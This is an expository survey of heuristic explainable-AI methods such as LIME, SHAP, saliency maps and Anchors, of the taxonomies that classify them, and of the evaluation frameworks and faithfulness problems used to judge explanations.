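# Heuristic Explainable AI: The Main Surveys and the Problem of Judging Explanations Without Guarantees

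## What heuristic explanation methods produce, and why there is no answer key

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the part of machine learning research that aims to give people an understandable account of why a model produced its output. A model is a function fitted to past data. It takes an input, such as the answers on a loan form or the pixels of a photograph, and returns a prediction. Some models are small enough to read, but a deep neural network can contain millions of fitted numbers, and reading them would not tell a loan applicant why the model scored the application as it did. Researchers have therefore built methods that take a trained model as it is and produce a separate, simpler account of what it did, called a post-hoc explanation.

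Most of these methods are heuristic. They follow a reasonable procedure and return a readable explanation, but they don't prove that it describes the model correctly. People still use these explanations to decide whether to rely on a prediction, to find faults in a model, or to contest a decision.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. Each main kind of method would give the applicant a different type of explanation.

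| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might receive |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A score for each answer on the form: income −0.31, existing debt −0.12, years at current address +0.04 |
| Rule | If the FICO score (a US credit score) is 649 or lower, the model almost always predicts a bad loan |
| Counterfactual | With an income of £45,000, the model would have approved the loan |
| Similar training example | Three past applications that closely resemble this one, all of which ended in default |
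| Concept | "Unstable employment" pushed the score down, although no single box on the form records it |
| Surrogate model | A decision tree with four questions that imitates the bank's model |
| Written text | "Your income is low in relation to your existing debts" |

The income figures are an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In *Anchors* (2018), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin extracted the rule from a model of loans on the Lending Club website. The other entries are invented.

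The entries make different claims. A feature attribution divides the score among the answers on the form but doesn't show the applicant what would have helped. A counterfactual describes a change that would have helped, and anyone able to run the model can check it by changing the income, holding everything else fixed and running the model again. That check does not establish that income was the main reason, since a smaller debt might have reversed the decision too. Wachter and colleagues accept this. They define the ideal counterfactual as the smallest change that yields the other outcome, but they leave open how to measure "smallest" and recommend offering several counterfactuals. They also state that a counterfactual describes how a decision depends on outside facts and is not meant to convey the model's internal logic.

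A surrogate model such as a simple decision tree cannot reproduce everything a complex model does. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the tree is meant to cover all inputs, readers will draw wrong conclusions because they cannot tell where it differs from the complex model. Many researchers have settled for imitating the model near one input at a time.

### Four methods, step by step

The best-known method of that local type is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it. The procedure has five steps:

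1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar pixels. On a loan form they could be the individual answers.
2. Make several thousand altered copies of the input by switching off parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output, $f(z)$.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
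5. Fit a linear model $g$ that uses at most $K$ of the parts and makes the weighted error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $z'$ lists which parts the copy $z$ still has. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation, so LIME uses a surrogate model to produce a feature attribution.

The user of LIME must choose the parts, the distance, $\sigma$ and $K$. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, which no list of patches can express. Second, the model may be so nonlinear near the input that no linear function fits it. In that case, they suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They consider the method fairly robust to random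 variation in the sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that fitting a LIME explanation introduces several sources of uncertainty.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, tried to replace LIME's hand-picked weights with something more principled. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the model's output. If $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known, then feature $i$ receives

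$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Feature $i$'s score is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the features one at a time. Lundberg and Lee prove that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only this one has all three of these properties: the scores plus a fixed starting value sum to the model's actual output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or the third.

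The theorem takes $v$ as given, but $v$ is hard to define. Most models cannot accept inputs with missing values, so "removing" a feature means averaging the model's output over values the feature might have had. Lundberg and Lee define the average over values that are likely given the known features. This is hard to compute, so they also offer a shortcut that treats the features as independent and draws the missing values without regard to the known ones.

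A small example shows how much the definition and the shortcut can differ. Suppose the bank's model outputs 1 (refuse) for everyone with a low income and 0 for everyone else, and ignores postcodes. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and all of them, and no one else, live in one postcode district. The expected output is ½ when nothing is known about an applicant. For a low-income applicant, revealing the income raises it to 1. Under the definition, revealing only the postcode also raises it to 1, because everybody in that district has a low income. Averaged over the two orders, income and postcode receive ¼ each. The shortcut treats postcode and income as independent, so revealing only the postcode leaves the expected output at ½, and the scores are ½ for income and 0 for postcode. The applicant would be told either that the postcode counted as much as income or that it played no part.

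Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the assumptions behind such scores, describe another common way to define a feature's absence, which is to replace its value with the one from a fixed reference input, such as a row of zeros. They note that the definition and the shortcut agree only when the features are independent, and answers on a loan form rarely are.

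Gradient saliency is older than LIME and SHAP, and much cheaper to run. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the observation that in a linear model the size of each weight shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score $S_c$ with respect to the pixels. Back-propagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, delivers all of them in a single pass. The saliency map then takes the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels $k$ at each pixel,

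$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

and displays the result as a heat map. Bright pixels are those where a tiny change would move the score most.

Explanations based on the effect of tiny changes to an input can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a method that scores importance by the gradient assigns $x$ none, although the output depends only on $x$. The same could happen with an applicant whose income is far below a bank's threshold. One more pound would not change the decision, so the gradient for income is zero even though income is the reason for the refusal.

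Anchors, by the same three researchers who built LIME, returns a rule in place of scores. The search begins with an empty rule and adds conditions from the applicant's own form one at a time. To judge a candidate, the algorithm draws many artificial applications that satisfy the rule, fills in the remaining answers from real data, and counts how often the model gives the same output as before. That share is the rule's precision. Running the model is costly, so the algorithm concentrates its samples on the candidates that are hardest to separate. It carries the ten best rules forward at each round and finally returns the one that applies to the most cases, among those that meet

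$$P\big(\text{precision}(A) \geq \tau\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

with $\tau$ at 0.95 and $\delta$ at 0.05 in the experiments that Ribeiro and colleagues report. A rule can therefore pass and still fail for one in twenty of the sampled cases. Rules also become unwieldy when a decision is close. For a man whom an income model placed above $50,000 with a probability of only 0.57, the search returned a rule with nine conditions, including his race, sex, age band and occupation. Such a rule covers hardly anyone else.

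### Formal and non-formal explanations

The idea of treating these methods as one group comes largely from their critics. Joao Marques-Silva, a computer scientist who works on automated reasoning, and his co-authors develop explanations that a logic solver can prove correct, and they needed a name for the other methods. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) divided the field into "heuristic" and "non-heuristic" approaches, according to whether a method gives formal guarantees on its results. Later papers from the same group say "non-formal". *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) applies that label to LIME, SHAP, Anchors and saliency maps, and even to proposals for models that people can read directly. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) uses the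 stronger term "non-rigorous" and discusses the myths that surround these methods.

A formal explanation, by contrast, meets a logical definition, and the algorithm that computes it ensures that it provably holds for the model. For the refused loan, it might be a set of answers that forces a refusal whatever the other answers are. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that non-formal explanations can fail to meet this standard. His example is an explanation that fits a declined loan application and an approved one equally well, so it doesn't tell the declined applicant why the loan was refused.

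The objection is serious, but the label deserves some caution. Anchors does carry a statistical guarantee, so "no guarantees" is too sweeping for it, although the guarantee applies to artificial samples and tolerates exceptions. Formal methods provide guarantees, but Izza and colleagues concede that these methods do not scale to some models and can return explanations that people struggle to relate to. The researchers who build and use the heuristic methods call their work explainable AI, or simply explaining predictions, and seldom describe it as non-formal.

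### Marking an explanation

A bank can check its model's predictions by waiting to see which borrowers repay. To check an explanation, it would need a correct account of how the model arrived at its output, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, identifies as a central obstacle that a ground truth for explanations requires knowledge of the model's internal reasoning. Owning the model does not help much, since the bank can look up every number in its network and still have no such account.

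One way around the problem is to test a method on models simple enough to read. To test LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions on product reviews, limiting each to ten features for any one prediction so that they knew which words the model had used. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words. This is good evidence about LIME on small models, but the experiment cannot test whether the result carries over to deep networks, where LIME is needed.

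Without a reference to check against, people tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to people. Dembinsky and colleagues use heat maps for an image classifier to show why plausibility is a poor guide to faithfulness. If the map for a correctly labelled animal highlights the background, the model may have a flaw and really rely on the background, or it may use the animal and the map may be wrong. The map would look the same in both cases. A map that highlights the animal is no more reliable, because a flawed model combined with a flawed explanation can also produce it. A viewer who judges by appearances may therefore lose confidence in a sound model or, worse, gain confidence in a broken one.

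In a well-known experiment with LIME, the odd-looking map was right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, which they had picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students said they trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME highlight the snow behind a misclassified husky, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers knew the students had drawn the right conclusion because they had planted the flaw themselves. If the classifier had come from somewhere else, the highlighted snow might have been an artefact of LIME.

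The same ambiguity affects tests that compare a heat map with the position of the object in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects in a public competition and did respectably for a network trained only on image labels. That shows the maps are useful for finding objects. A faithful map may also highlight areas outside the object, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly for which the leaf also contributed to the label. Similarly, agreement with human intuition, which Lundberg and Lee count in SHAP's favour, is evidence of faithfulness only if the people consulted know how the model works.

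Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test that could distinguish faults in the model from faults in the explanation method and from side effects of altering the input. They found none, so they turned to axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. For example, a feature that alone changes the output should get a non-zero score. From these axioms they derived Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradients along the way.

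Axioms rule out some bad methods, but they do not leave a single correct answer, even for a function that everyone understands. One example is the function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, the first number is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients credits it with the whole change. Shapley's method switches the numbers from baseline to input one at a time and averages over both orders. The output changes only when the second number is switched, so each number gets ½. Both sets of scores add up to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one over the other. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to publish those assumptions alongside the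 scores.

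## The surveys of methods: how Guidotti and others sorted the field

By 2018 researchers had published dozens of methods for explaining models, but they did not agree on what counted as an explanation. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, sorted the methods by the problem each one solves. They call any model whose reasoning people cannot follow a black box. They wanted researchers to be able to look up the methods that fit a particular model and need. Several later surveys built on their scheme.

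### Four problems

Guidotti and colleagues write the black box as a function $b$ that takes a record $x$ with $m$ features and returns a label. $D$ is a data set of records and labels. They define each problem by what a solution has to produce. Their main table lists 54 methods, and the right-hand column below gives the number that fall under each problem.

| Problem | What a solution produces | Example for the bank | Methods |
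|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | $f(b,D)=c_g$, a readable model that imitates the black box on all inputs | A decision tree that imitates the whole lending model | 22 |
| Outcome explanation | $f(b,D)=c_l$, a readable model that imitates the black box locally, and from it an explanation $e=\varepsilon_l(b,c_l,x)$ of one output | The reasons for one refusal | 7 |
| Inspection | $f(b,D)=v$, a display of how the black box behaves | A curve showing how the score changes with income | 13 |
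| Transparent design | $\mathcal{L}_c(D)=c$, a readable model trained directly on the data | A short list of lending rules that the bank uses in place of a black box | 12 |

Trepan, a 1996 method by Craven and colleagues, was an early solution to the model explanation problem. It runs a neural network on many inputs and grows a decision tree from the outputs. An ordinary decision tree runs short of data near the bottom, where each branch covers only a few training cases. Trepan avoids this by running the network on as many extra inputs as each split needs. Most of the older methods in the survey also imitate whole models, but Guidotti and colleagues observed that explanations of single outcomes were becoming the most studied.

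Within each problem, Guidotti and others sort methods by the form of the explanation, the type of black box and the type of data (tables, images or text). They distinguish eight forms of explanation: decision trees, rules, feature importance, saliency masks, sensitivity analysis, partial dependence plots (curves of the average prediction as one feature varies), prototypes (typical examples) and the activity of individual neurons. They also record whether a method relies on random changes to the data and whether it needs only the inputs and outputs of the black box, in which case it works for any model.

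Guidotti and colleagues classify LIME, which fits a linear model around one input, as a method of outcome explanation. It explains through feature importance and works with any black box and any type of data. They call it a weak point that LIME has to convert every input into a list of parts that are present or absent. Their discussion of random changes to inputs raises a more serious problem. Other researchers had shown that a change too small for a person to see can make a deep network label a picture of a tomato as a dog. In theory, then, a method for images or text should not change its inputs completely at random, since the network may respond in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Guidotti and colleagues cite LIME as a method that does not follow this advice in practice.

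The scheme can be rearranged without much loss. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the four problems but groups the methods by data type, which suits a reader who starts with a particular type of data, such as images or tables.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

Transparent design differs from the other three problems because it involves no black box. Lipton (2016) had drawn a similar line two years earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what researchers mean when they call a model interpretable. Some mean that the model is transparent, so a person can understand how it works. Others mean that a person can get useful information from the model afterwards, through a post-hoc explanation such as a text, a heat map or a set of similar examples. Lipton adds that people's accounts of their own decisions are also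 post-hoc, and may come from a different process than the decisions did.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work through the entire model in a reasonable time, though researchers who run studies with people use the word for how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Decomposability means that a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately. Algorithmic transparency means that a person can understand the training algorithm well enough to prove, for instance, that it will arrive at a unique solution.

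On this account, no family of models is inherently readable. A deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of features can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight in a small linear model can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

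In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) made Lipton's distinction the main division of the field. They order his three levels of transparency so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. They class linear and logistic regression, decision trees, nearest neighbours, rules, additive models and Bayesian models as transparent. Their overview table marks post-hoc analysis as "not needed" for all of these, but as needed for tree ensembles, support vector machines and neural networks.

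The table separates the two groups of models more sharply than their text does. In the text, they write that a decision tree loses simulatability as it grows, and that logistic regression may require post-hoc explanation when the audience is not expert. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when shown probabilities, and in 46 percent when shown natural frequencies (such as "3 in 100"). Which group a model belongs to therefore depends on its size and on who is reading it, as Lipton had argued.

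Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for readable models, and her colleagues survey methods for building them in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). They write that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. This is not true of all reviews, since Lipton, Guidotti and colleagues, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues all make the distinction. But the criticism has some basis. Guidotti and colleagues list a method by Kononenko and colleagues under transparent design, although it uses game theory to explain individual predictions and they say in the same paragraph that it works with any black box. By their own definitions, it belongs under outcome explanation.

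If a readable model predicts as well as a black box, a bank has little reason to use the black box and explain it afterwards. Surveys commonly assume that readable models predict less well. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, describes this trade-off between performance and explainability as well known, but notes that Rudin disagrees. She argues that, with enough time and expertise, readable models can solve most if not all machine learning problems satisfactorily. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that complex models are not always more accurate, particularly when the data are well structured and the features are of high quality. But they expect a trade-off when the function to be learned is complex and the data are varied and plentiful enough for a flexible model to learn it.

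Lipton points out that a linear model often needs heavily processed features to match a deep network, and a person may no longer be able to say what those features mean. The model then keeps its simple form but loses decomposability. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which at least remain recognisable.

The case for a readable model is fairly strong in lending. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The models use features an applicant can understand, such as the number of late payments. The case is weaker for photographs and free text, where Guidotti and colleagues find that the usual readable models cannot be applied directly.

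Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* reached its third edition in 2025. Its chapter *Methods Overview* first separates models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc methods. It then divides post-hoc methods into those that work for any model and those that work for only one type. Methods that work for any model are either local, explaining single predictions, or global, describing average behaviour. Molnar prefers interpretable models for justifying decisions because their explanations often describe faithfully how the model made a prediction. He is more doubtful about LIME and SHAP, which he regards as a kind of model on top of the model and possibly unsuitable when the stakes are high. He exempts counterfactuals from this doubt because they show what the model itself predicts for a changed input.

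He also shows that the boundary between readable models and post-hoc methods can be thin. In a linear regression, multiplying each feature by its coefficient and subtracting that feature's average effect in the data gives Shapley values, which most people would class as a post-hoc explanation for black boxes. The readable model and the post-hoc method give the same numbers in this case, so the dispute concerns models where they differ.

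A reader can also understand a model and still draw the wrong conclusion about the world from it. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who read the model correctly and used it to decide whom to treat first would have put patients with asthma in danger. Molnar adds that several models can predict about equally well but have different interpretations, so it is unclear which one to interpret.

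### One method under several headings

The surveys disagree about how to sort explanation methods as well as about readable models. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain taxonomies of these methods, and found four ways of building a taxonomy. Some authors sort methods by how they work, such as whether they alter inputs or use the gradients inside a network. Others sort by what a method returns. A third group classifies every method on several independent dimensions, such as whether it is local or global. The rest, including Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, mix these approaches.

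LIME illustrates the result. The table adds three overviews that are not in Speith's sample: the survey by Guidotti and colleagues, Molnar's textbook, and Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018). The last of these analyses 381 papers from 2004 to 2018 and covers methods, their evaluation and the people who receive explanations. The entries for a 2021 overview by McDermid and colleagues and for Vilone and Longo's *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* come from Speith's comparison.

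| Overview | Where LIME appears | What the heading describes |
|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Outcome explanation, by feature importance | The problem and the form of the answer |
| Adadi and Berrada | Surrogate models, within visualisation | The technique |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explanation by simplification, and also local explanation | The technique and the scope |
| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance, perturbation-based | The result and the way of working |
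| Vilone and Longo | Mixed | The format of the output |
| Molnar | Local, for any model | The scope and the access required |

Most of these entries are compatible because they describe different steps of the same procedure. LIME alters one input, fits a surrogate model to the outputs and returns feature scores. Problems arise when a scheme presents such headings as alternatives. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide post-hoc explanations into text, visual, local, example-based, simplification and feature relevance. "Local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "visual" to how it looks, and "simplification" to how the method produced it. A LIME heat map fits four of these categories, since it is local and visual, comes from a simplified model and scores features. Speith counts LIME as a plausible member of all four, and considers it misleading to draw them side by side as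 if they were mutually exclusive.

The heading a survey puts a method under can affect how people test it. Someone who thinks of LIME as a surrogate model would check how closely the linear model matches the black box near the input. Someone who thinks of it as a feature attribution would naturally remove the words with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail the other.

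Some of the conflicts are about more than labels. McDermid and colleagues class Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the input, as gradient-based. They class DeepLIFT, another method for scoring the inputs of a neural network, as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller, in a 2019 overview, do the reverse. Both overviews are meant to describe how the methods work, so a difference in purpose does not explain the disagreement. It probably arises because Integrated Gradients fits both categories, since it computes gradients at altered versions of the input. Guidotti and colleagues put Integrated Gradients in a third category, inspection, even though it attributes a single prediction to the input features, which is how they describe outcome explanation.

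Speith also found counterfactuals classed as local explanations in one survey and as example-based explanations in another. He proposes recording each method on separate dimensions instead of under a single heading, with more than one entry allowed where necessary. This would solve the problem of classifying LIME, but deciding whether Integrated Gradients works by perturbation would still require a sharper definition of perturbation. A scheme with many dimensions also becomes hard to use as an overview, and Speith mentions one proposal with more than thirty. There are now so many taxonomies that Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) surveyed the surveys themselves in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*.

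### Where language models strain the schemes

Guidotti and colleagues wrote their definitions for classifiers. Their black box takes a fixed number of features and returns one label, and their typical text tasks are detecting spam and identifying topics. A large language model accepts a prompt of almost any length and produces a long answer one piece at a time, with each piece depending on those before it. Before LIME can explain such an answer, someone has to choose a number for it to explain, such as the probability of one word, the probability of the whole answer, or a score for how far the answer changes when part of the prompt is missing. Different choices can lead to different explanations, and the four problem definitions do not cover this choice.

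Model explanation is the hardest category to apply to language models. A decision tree can imitate a lending model reasonably well, but it is hard to see what small, readable model could imitate a system that writes essays and computer code. Model inspection is easier to apply because it does not require a surrogate. Guidotti and colleagues already included a network trained on text in which one neuron could tell positive from negative sentiment. The 2025 edition of Molnar's book keeps the established division and adds a separate branch for neural networks, with methods for finding learned features and concepts, drawing saliency maps, constructing inputs that fool the network, and tracing influential training examples. All of these can in principle be applied to a language model, since it is a neural network.

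The category of written explanations has changed because a single language model can now produce both the decision and the explanation, whereas the older schemes assume a predictor and a separate explanation method. In Lipton's example, one model chose the moves in a game and a second model, trained on explanations from human players, learned to put the strategy into words. Lipton warned that the second model's output might not describe the first model's decisions, however plausible it sounded. The warning still applies to a single model, because it produces the explanation as a further output, and doing so need not repeat the computation that led to the decision.

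### Do the surveys ask whether an explanation is correct?

Critics complain that these surveys catalogue methods without assessing whether their explanations are correct. Adadi and Berrada similarly wrote that the survey by Guidotti and colleagues emphasised the mechanisms of interpretability and ignored evaluation. Marques-Silva criticises the whole field, arguing that most of its methods lack rigour, and calls for the computed explanations to be certified.

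Adadi and Berrada overstate their case. Guidotti and colleagues require a surrogate to imitate the black box, and they define a measure of how well it does so, which they call fidelity. In its simplest form this is the share of records on which the surrogate $c$ and the black box $b$ return the same label:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[c(x) = b(x)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of test records, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness because it compares only outputs, not the reasons for them. In the earlier example, a bank model refuses everyone with a low income, and one postcode district contains all the low-income applicants and nobody else. A surrogate tree that checks only whether an applicant lives in that district agrees with the model about every real applicant. Its fidelity is 100 percent,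 yet it gives the wrong reason for each decision. Testing it on artificial applicants with a low income and a different postcode would expose the mistake, so measured fidelity depends on which records the tester includes.

The definitions also set no minimum fidelity, and for inspection they require only a representation of the black box's behaviour, with no measure of its accuracy. The main table records whether each paper offers examples, code and data, but not how well its method scored on fidelity or any other measure. A reader can therefore use the table to find methods that solve the same problem, but not to decide which to trust. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their conclusion, where they write that the field has no agreed definition of an explanation and has neglected the properties an explanation should guarantee, including soundness and completeness.

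Adadi and Berrada devote a section to evaluation and observe that little work addresses it. They also caution that there is no theoretical guarantee that a simple surrogate represents the complex model. But the evaluation framework they adopt from an earlier proposal relies largely on people. At its most demanding level, experts use the explanations in a real task, and at an intermediate level, lay people do simpler tasks. The remaining level involves no people, but it is meant for types of model that already have some validation, for instance from experiments with people. Such tests can show that an explanation is useful, but not necessarily that it is faithful, since a false explanation may still help someone reach a good decision.

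The complaint fits Barredo Arrieta and colleagues better, although they are open about it. They call for general, quantifiable metrics and refer to existing work on measuring fidelity, trust and user satisfaction, but they decline to design metrics themselves until the community agrees on what explainability is. Agreement may take a while, since they list nine goals that researchers pursue with explanations, from fairness to privacy, and report that hardly any two papers agree on them. They call an AI system explainable if it gives an audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The word "functioning" can be read as implying accuracy, but the definition does not explicitly require it, so a clear, simple and false account might pass. Elsewhere they quote the stricter definition of Guidotti and colleagues, under which an explanation must be both comprehensible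 and an accurate proxy for the decision maker.

Lipton puts the problem most directly, though he doesn't catalogue metrics. He discusses a legal right to explanation and leaves open how anyone could prove an explanation "correct and not merely appeasing". He warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He also asks researchers who propose a post-hoc method to state its objective and show evidence that the method achieves it.

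*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to meeting that request. It concentrates on post-hoc explanations, especially for deep networks, and compares methods through theoretical analysis and extensive simulations as well as describing them. Most of the work on evaluation, however, appeared in separate reviews, such as those by Nauta and colleagues and by Dembinsky and colleagues, which sort the tests rather than the methods.

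## The surveys of evaluation: from anecdotes to 41 groups of metrics

In the mid-2010s, researchers who proposed an explanation method usually defended it in one of two ways. Some showed that it was useful in an application and inferred that people could interpret it. Others declared a class of models, such as short lists of rules, to be interpretable and looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that both defences rely on "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this standard was reasonable as a start, but it gives no way to decide, for example, whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one that relies on a few typical cases.

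### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the three-level framework that Adadi and Berrada later adopted. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real work. Loan officers could review refusals with and without explanations, for instance, while researchers count how many mistaken refusals the officers catch. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that volunteers can replace the loan officers. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation, and no people are involved.

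Testing an explanation in a real task gives strong evidence that it serves its purpose, but such tests are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that researchers should compare the results with those for explanations written by people. If a colleague's note helps loan officers more than the computed explanation does, the method still needs improvement.

In simplified tests, participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and its explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Predicting the output bears most directly on the model, because researchers compare the answers with the model's actual output, even when that output was wrong.

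Asking people to choose between explanations mostly measures plausibility. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people saw photographs of well-known animals, each with up to six heat maps from three methods. Participants were not told the methods' names and picked up to two maps per photograph as the best. ProtoPNet scored 1,045 points, ACE 763 and RISE 643. For some animals, the choices correlated strongly with the features that participants expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. These choices cannot establish which maps best described the network.

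Doshi-Velez and Kim accept computed proxies when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, when a method is immature, or when such experiments would be unethical. Outside these cases, a researcher could make rule lists shorter and shorter without knowing whether shorter lists help anyone. To connect proxies with real use, they propose a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Each cell would record how well a method worked in a task, and patterns in the table could reveal which properties of an explanation matter for which tasks. They acknowledge that filling the table would be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application.

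### What the authors of 312 methods did

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, examined how researchers evaluate new explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret", and found 606. Removing workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work left 361, of which 312 introduced an explanation method.

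A third of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Fifty-eight percent included at least one quantitative measure, and 22 percent included a study with people, though few of those studies involved experts in the field. The last two groups overlap. Some researchers who measured nothing argued that their model was interpretable by design. Nauta and colleagues cite the objection that such models should meet the same standard as post-hoc methods.

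Evaluation practice improved somewhat during the period, as the share of papers with quantitative measures rose slightly and the share with only anecdotes fell. An earlier review by Nunes and Jannach found that only 21 percent of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the choice of sources. Leading conferences select their papers carefully, so practice elsewhere could well be weaker.

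Nauta and colleagues also argue that an explanation is not simply good or bad. They collected the qualities other authors had proposed and reduced them to twelve properties, called Co-12.

| Concerns | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model |
| | Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs receive identical explanations |
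| | Continuity | Similar inputs receive similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | The explanation of a refusal differs from that of an approval |
| | Covariate complexity | It uses features and concepts that people understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | It is short |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation are clear |
| | Confidence | It includes accurate information about certainty |
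| User | Context | It is relevant to the user's needs |
| | Coherence | It agrees with what people know and believe, so it is plausible |
| | Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another. A heat map that marks a single relevant pixel may be correct but incomplete, while one that marks the whole image leaves nothing out but probably gives most pixels the wrong importance. Coherence and correctness can also conflict. LIME's map of the snow behind the husky correctly showed what the classifier had learned, but it would score badly if compared with the outline of the dog.

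Few papers measured more than a small part of this list. Of the 181 papers with quantitative measures, 73 covered one property, often coherence, and 56 covered two. Only three covered more than four. Papers most often measured coherence and output-completeness, which is how well an explanation accounts for the model's output. They measured correctness less often than either.

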